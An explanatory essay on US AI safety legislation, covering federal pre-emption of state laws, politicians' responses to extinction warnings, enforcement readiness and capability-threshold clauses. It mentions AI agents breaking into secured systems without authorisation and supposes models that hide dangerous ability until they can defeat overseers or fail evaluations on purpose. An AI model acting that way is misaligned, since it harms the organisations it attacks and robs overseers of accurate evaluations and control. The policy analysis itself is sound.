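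Other members of Congress want a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would prohibit releasing superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents had already demonstrated that ability, so a court would need to know how many of the other criteria a system had to meet. Some proposals rely on liability instead, such as a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. This would help a company like Hugging Face but could do nothing about extinction.

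### A bar on state laws about how developers build models

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, an effect American lawyers call pre-emption. Obernolte and Trahan's original discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI models. The bar would have covered what a developer does before deployment and expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

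Under such a rule, a state could prosecute someone who used a chatbot to defraud pensioners, but it couldn't require the developer to test the chatbot for dangerous abilities before release. State legislators would largely lose the choice between the two bills, because Congress would have barred them from passing the one on releases.

There is a good case for one national rule, because a developer releases the same model in every state and 50 different tests of whether it can help build a weapon would be wasteful. There has been little of this waste so far, since California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions and reporting requirements. The larger danger is that Congress could pass the bar on state laws without the safety rules that might replace them, which Saxena describes as a separate part of the draft. States would then have no power over how developers build models,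 and no federal safety rules would have replaced theirs.

The line between building and using AI is also hard to draw. Trahan's office said the bar would reach parts of SB 942, California's law on watermarks that help people recognise AI-generated content. The law requires developers to build the watermark into their systems, but its purpose is to stop people from deceiving others with fakes. A bar meant to leave laws against misuse in place could therefore weaken one of them.

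Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Illinois could keep its audits if Congress required weaker ones, and developers would still get a common minimum standard. This seems a better arrangement when nobody knows which safeguards will work, although a developer would have to follow the strictest state's rules or leave that state's market.

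President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. According to IAPP, before New York's act became law, he issued an executive order that threatened states with Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

### What politicians said about extinction and misuse

The politics changed quickly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill everybody. Reuters quotes him giving the end of the decade as the possible date, while WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes "in a decade", about six years later than the Reuters date. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him.

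Trump replied two days later that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. This is an odd reason not to take them seriously, since people usually find a warning more credible when it costs the speaker money. A better argument would have been that the leading companies might gain from rules that slowed their smaller rivals. Trump added that the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies. The export-control order against Anthropic's models in June gives this claim some support, although the order did not require a safety test.

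On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still make it harder for the companies to oppose a law requiring the same things, because they have publicly accepted those duties.

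Politicians who oppose or delay these laws disagree with different parts of the case for them. Trump denies that the danger is real. House Speaker Mike Johnson objected to the timing, saying Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Newsom accepted the danger and the need to act, but doubted that SB 1047 would reduce the risk. Evidence about the probability of extinction might therefore persuade Trump without answering Newsom's objection.

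Supporters have mostly argued for preventing harm before it happens, rather than from any particular estimate of its probability. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as quoted in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Representative Sam Liccardo argued that Congress had waited for documented harm from social media and was repeating the mistake with AI. He is concerned about both cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals their operators didn't intend, so he doesn't treat misuse and loss of control as competing priorities. Thune said that Congress could set rules for the most consequential threats without giving up America's lead in AI.

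The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, won a House seat. Democrats are therefore likely to press for a frontier law, but Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. If every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

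Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This shows strong interest in AI, but not necessarily in extinction, because the question also covered data centres, and voters approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict those. Someone who worries about a higher electricity bill may have no opinion on whether the commerce secretary should be able to suspend a model.

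The states may well act before Congress does. Democrats took six governorships from Republicans, for a total of 30, and gained full control of government in six more states. Unless Congress prevents them, those states could copy the Illinois law or revive the ban that California and New York gave up.

### How ready governments are to enforce such laws

Legislatures can pass a law more easily than they can find people to enforce it. The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries using 22 indicators in six areas. It found gaps in incident reporting and deployment controls, and at most seven countries had reasonably stable arrangements for overseeing data, supply chains and open models.

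The gaps were especially clear in reporting incidents, organising emergency responses, learning from incidents and sharing information across borders. These findings favour funding the bill on misuse, because many of the same systems would catch criminals. But most countries were also weak at technical evaluation and at verifying what companies tell them, which the bill on releases needs, so a country could pass SB 53 word for word and still have nobody able to judge whether a developer's risk assessment was any good.

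If anything, the figures probably make governments look better than they are. The assessors looked for publicly verifiable arrangements, such as laws, standards and official bodies, and a country can have all of these without enough staff to put them into practice. However, the assessors could have missed work that governments keep secret. The World Internet Conference warns against treating the results as a ranking.

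### Laws that adjust to evidence

Legislators who aren't sure how dangerous AI will become can write a law whose duties change as they learn more. Existing laws do this only to a limited extent. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so an outdated threshold remains in force until the legislature amends it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments proposed at one stage to SB 1047 would have let a new state division itself update the definition from 2027. That would have been faster, but officials could have extended a costly law to new companies without a vote.

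SB 53 requires large developers to define thresholds based on what a model can do, but each company sets its own. A statute could instead set common thresholds, with light reporting duties for most frontier models and stricter duties for any that could, for example, help a beginner make a pathogen.

Officials can use emergency powers against a sudden danger only if they know about it. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents six days before OpenAI noticed the attack, so the commerce secretary would have had nothing to suspend. The FRONTIER Act's "imminent" standard may also be too strict. A model that behaved well until it could defeat its overseers would give no sign that a catastrophe was imminent. A lower standard, such as reasonable grounds to suspect a serious danger, would let the government act earlier but make the power easier to abuse. A short time limit and a quick court appeal would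 reduce that risk.

Expiry dates matter most when a legislature can't agree on what to do next. Developers are then freed from an expiring safety law by default, and states regain their powers if a bar on state laws expires. Three years is a long time for either kind of law, given how fast AI is improving.

A clause combining a capability threshold with a review and an expiry date might read:

> A developer shall not release a model that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts at the regulator's simulated attack on a company network, until the regulator has accepted a safety case for it. The regulator shall review the 10% figure every year and may change it after publishing its reasons. This section expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

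The clause's weakness is that it doesn't specify how many attempts to make or who makes them. Suppose a model's true success rate is 20%, twice the limit. In a test of ten attempts, there is about a 38% chance that it would succeed at most once, and the developer could then release it. With 100 attempts, the chance of such a mistake falls below 1%. AISI paid about $85 for each run of a similar test. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about $8,500, so the clause should require at least that many and have the regulator run them.

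More attempts wouldn't help if the model failed on purpose, or if the developer had trained it to do badly at that attack. The regulator could keep the attack's details secret and change them often, but the clause would still cover only hacking. A model that passed could be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test.
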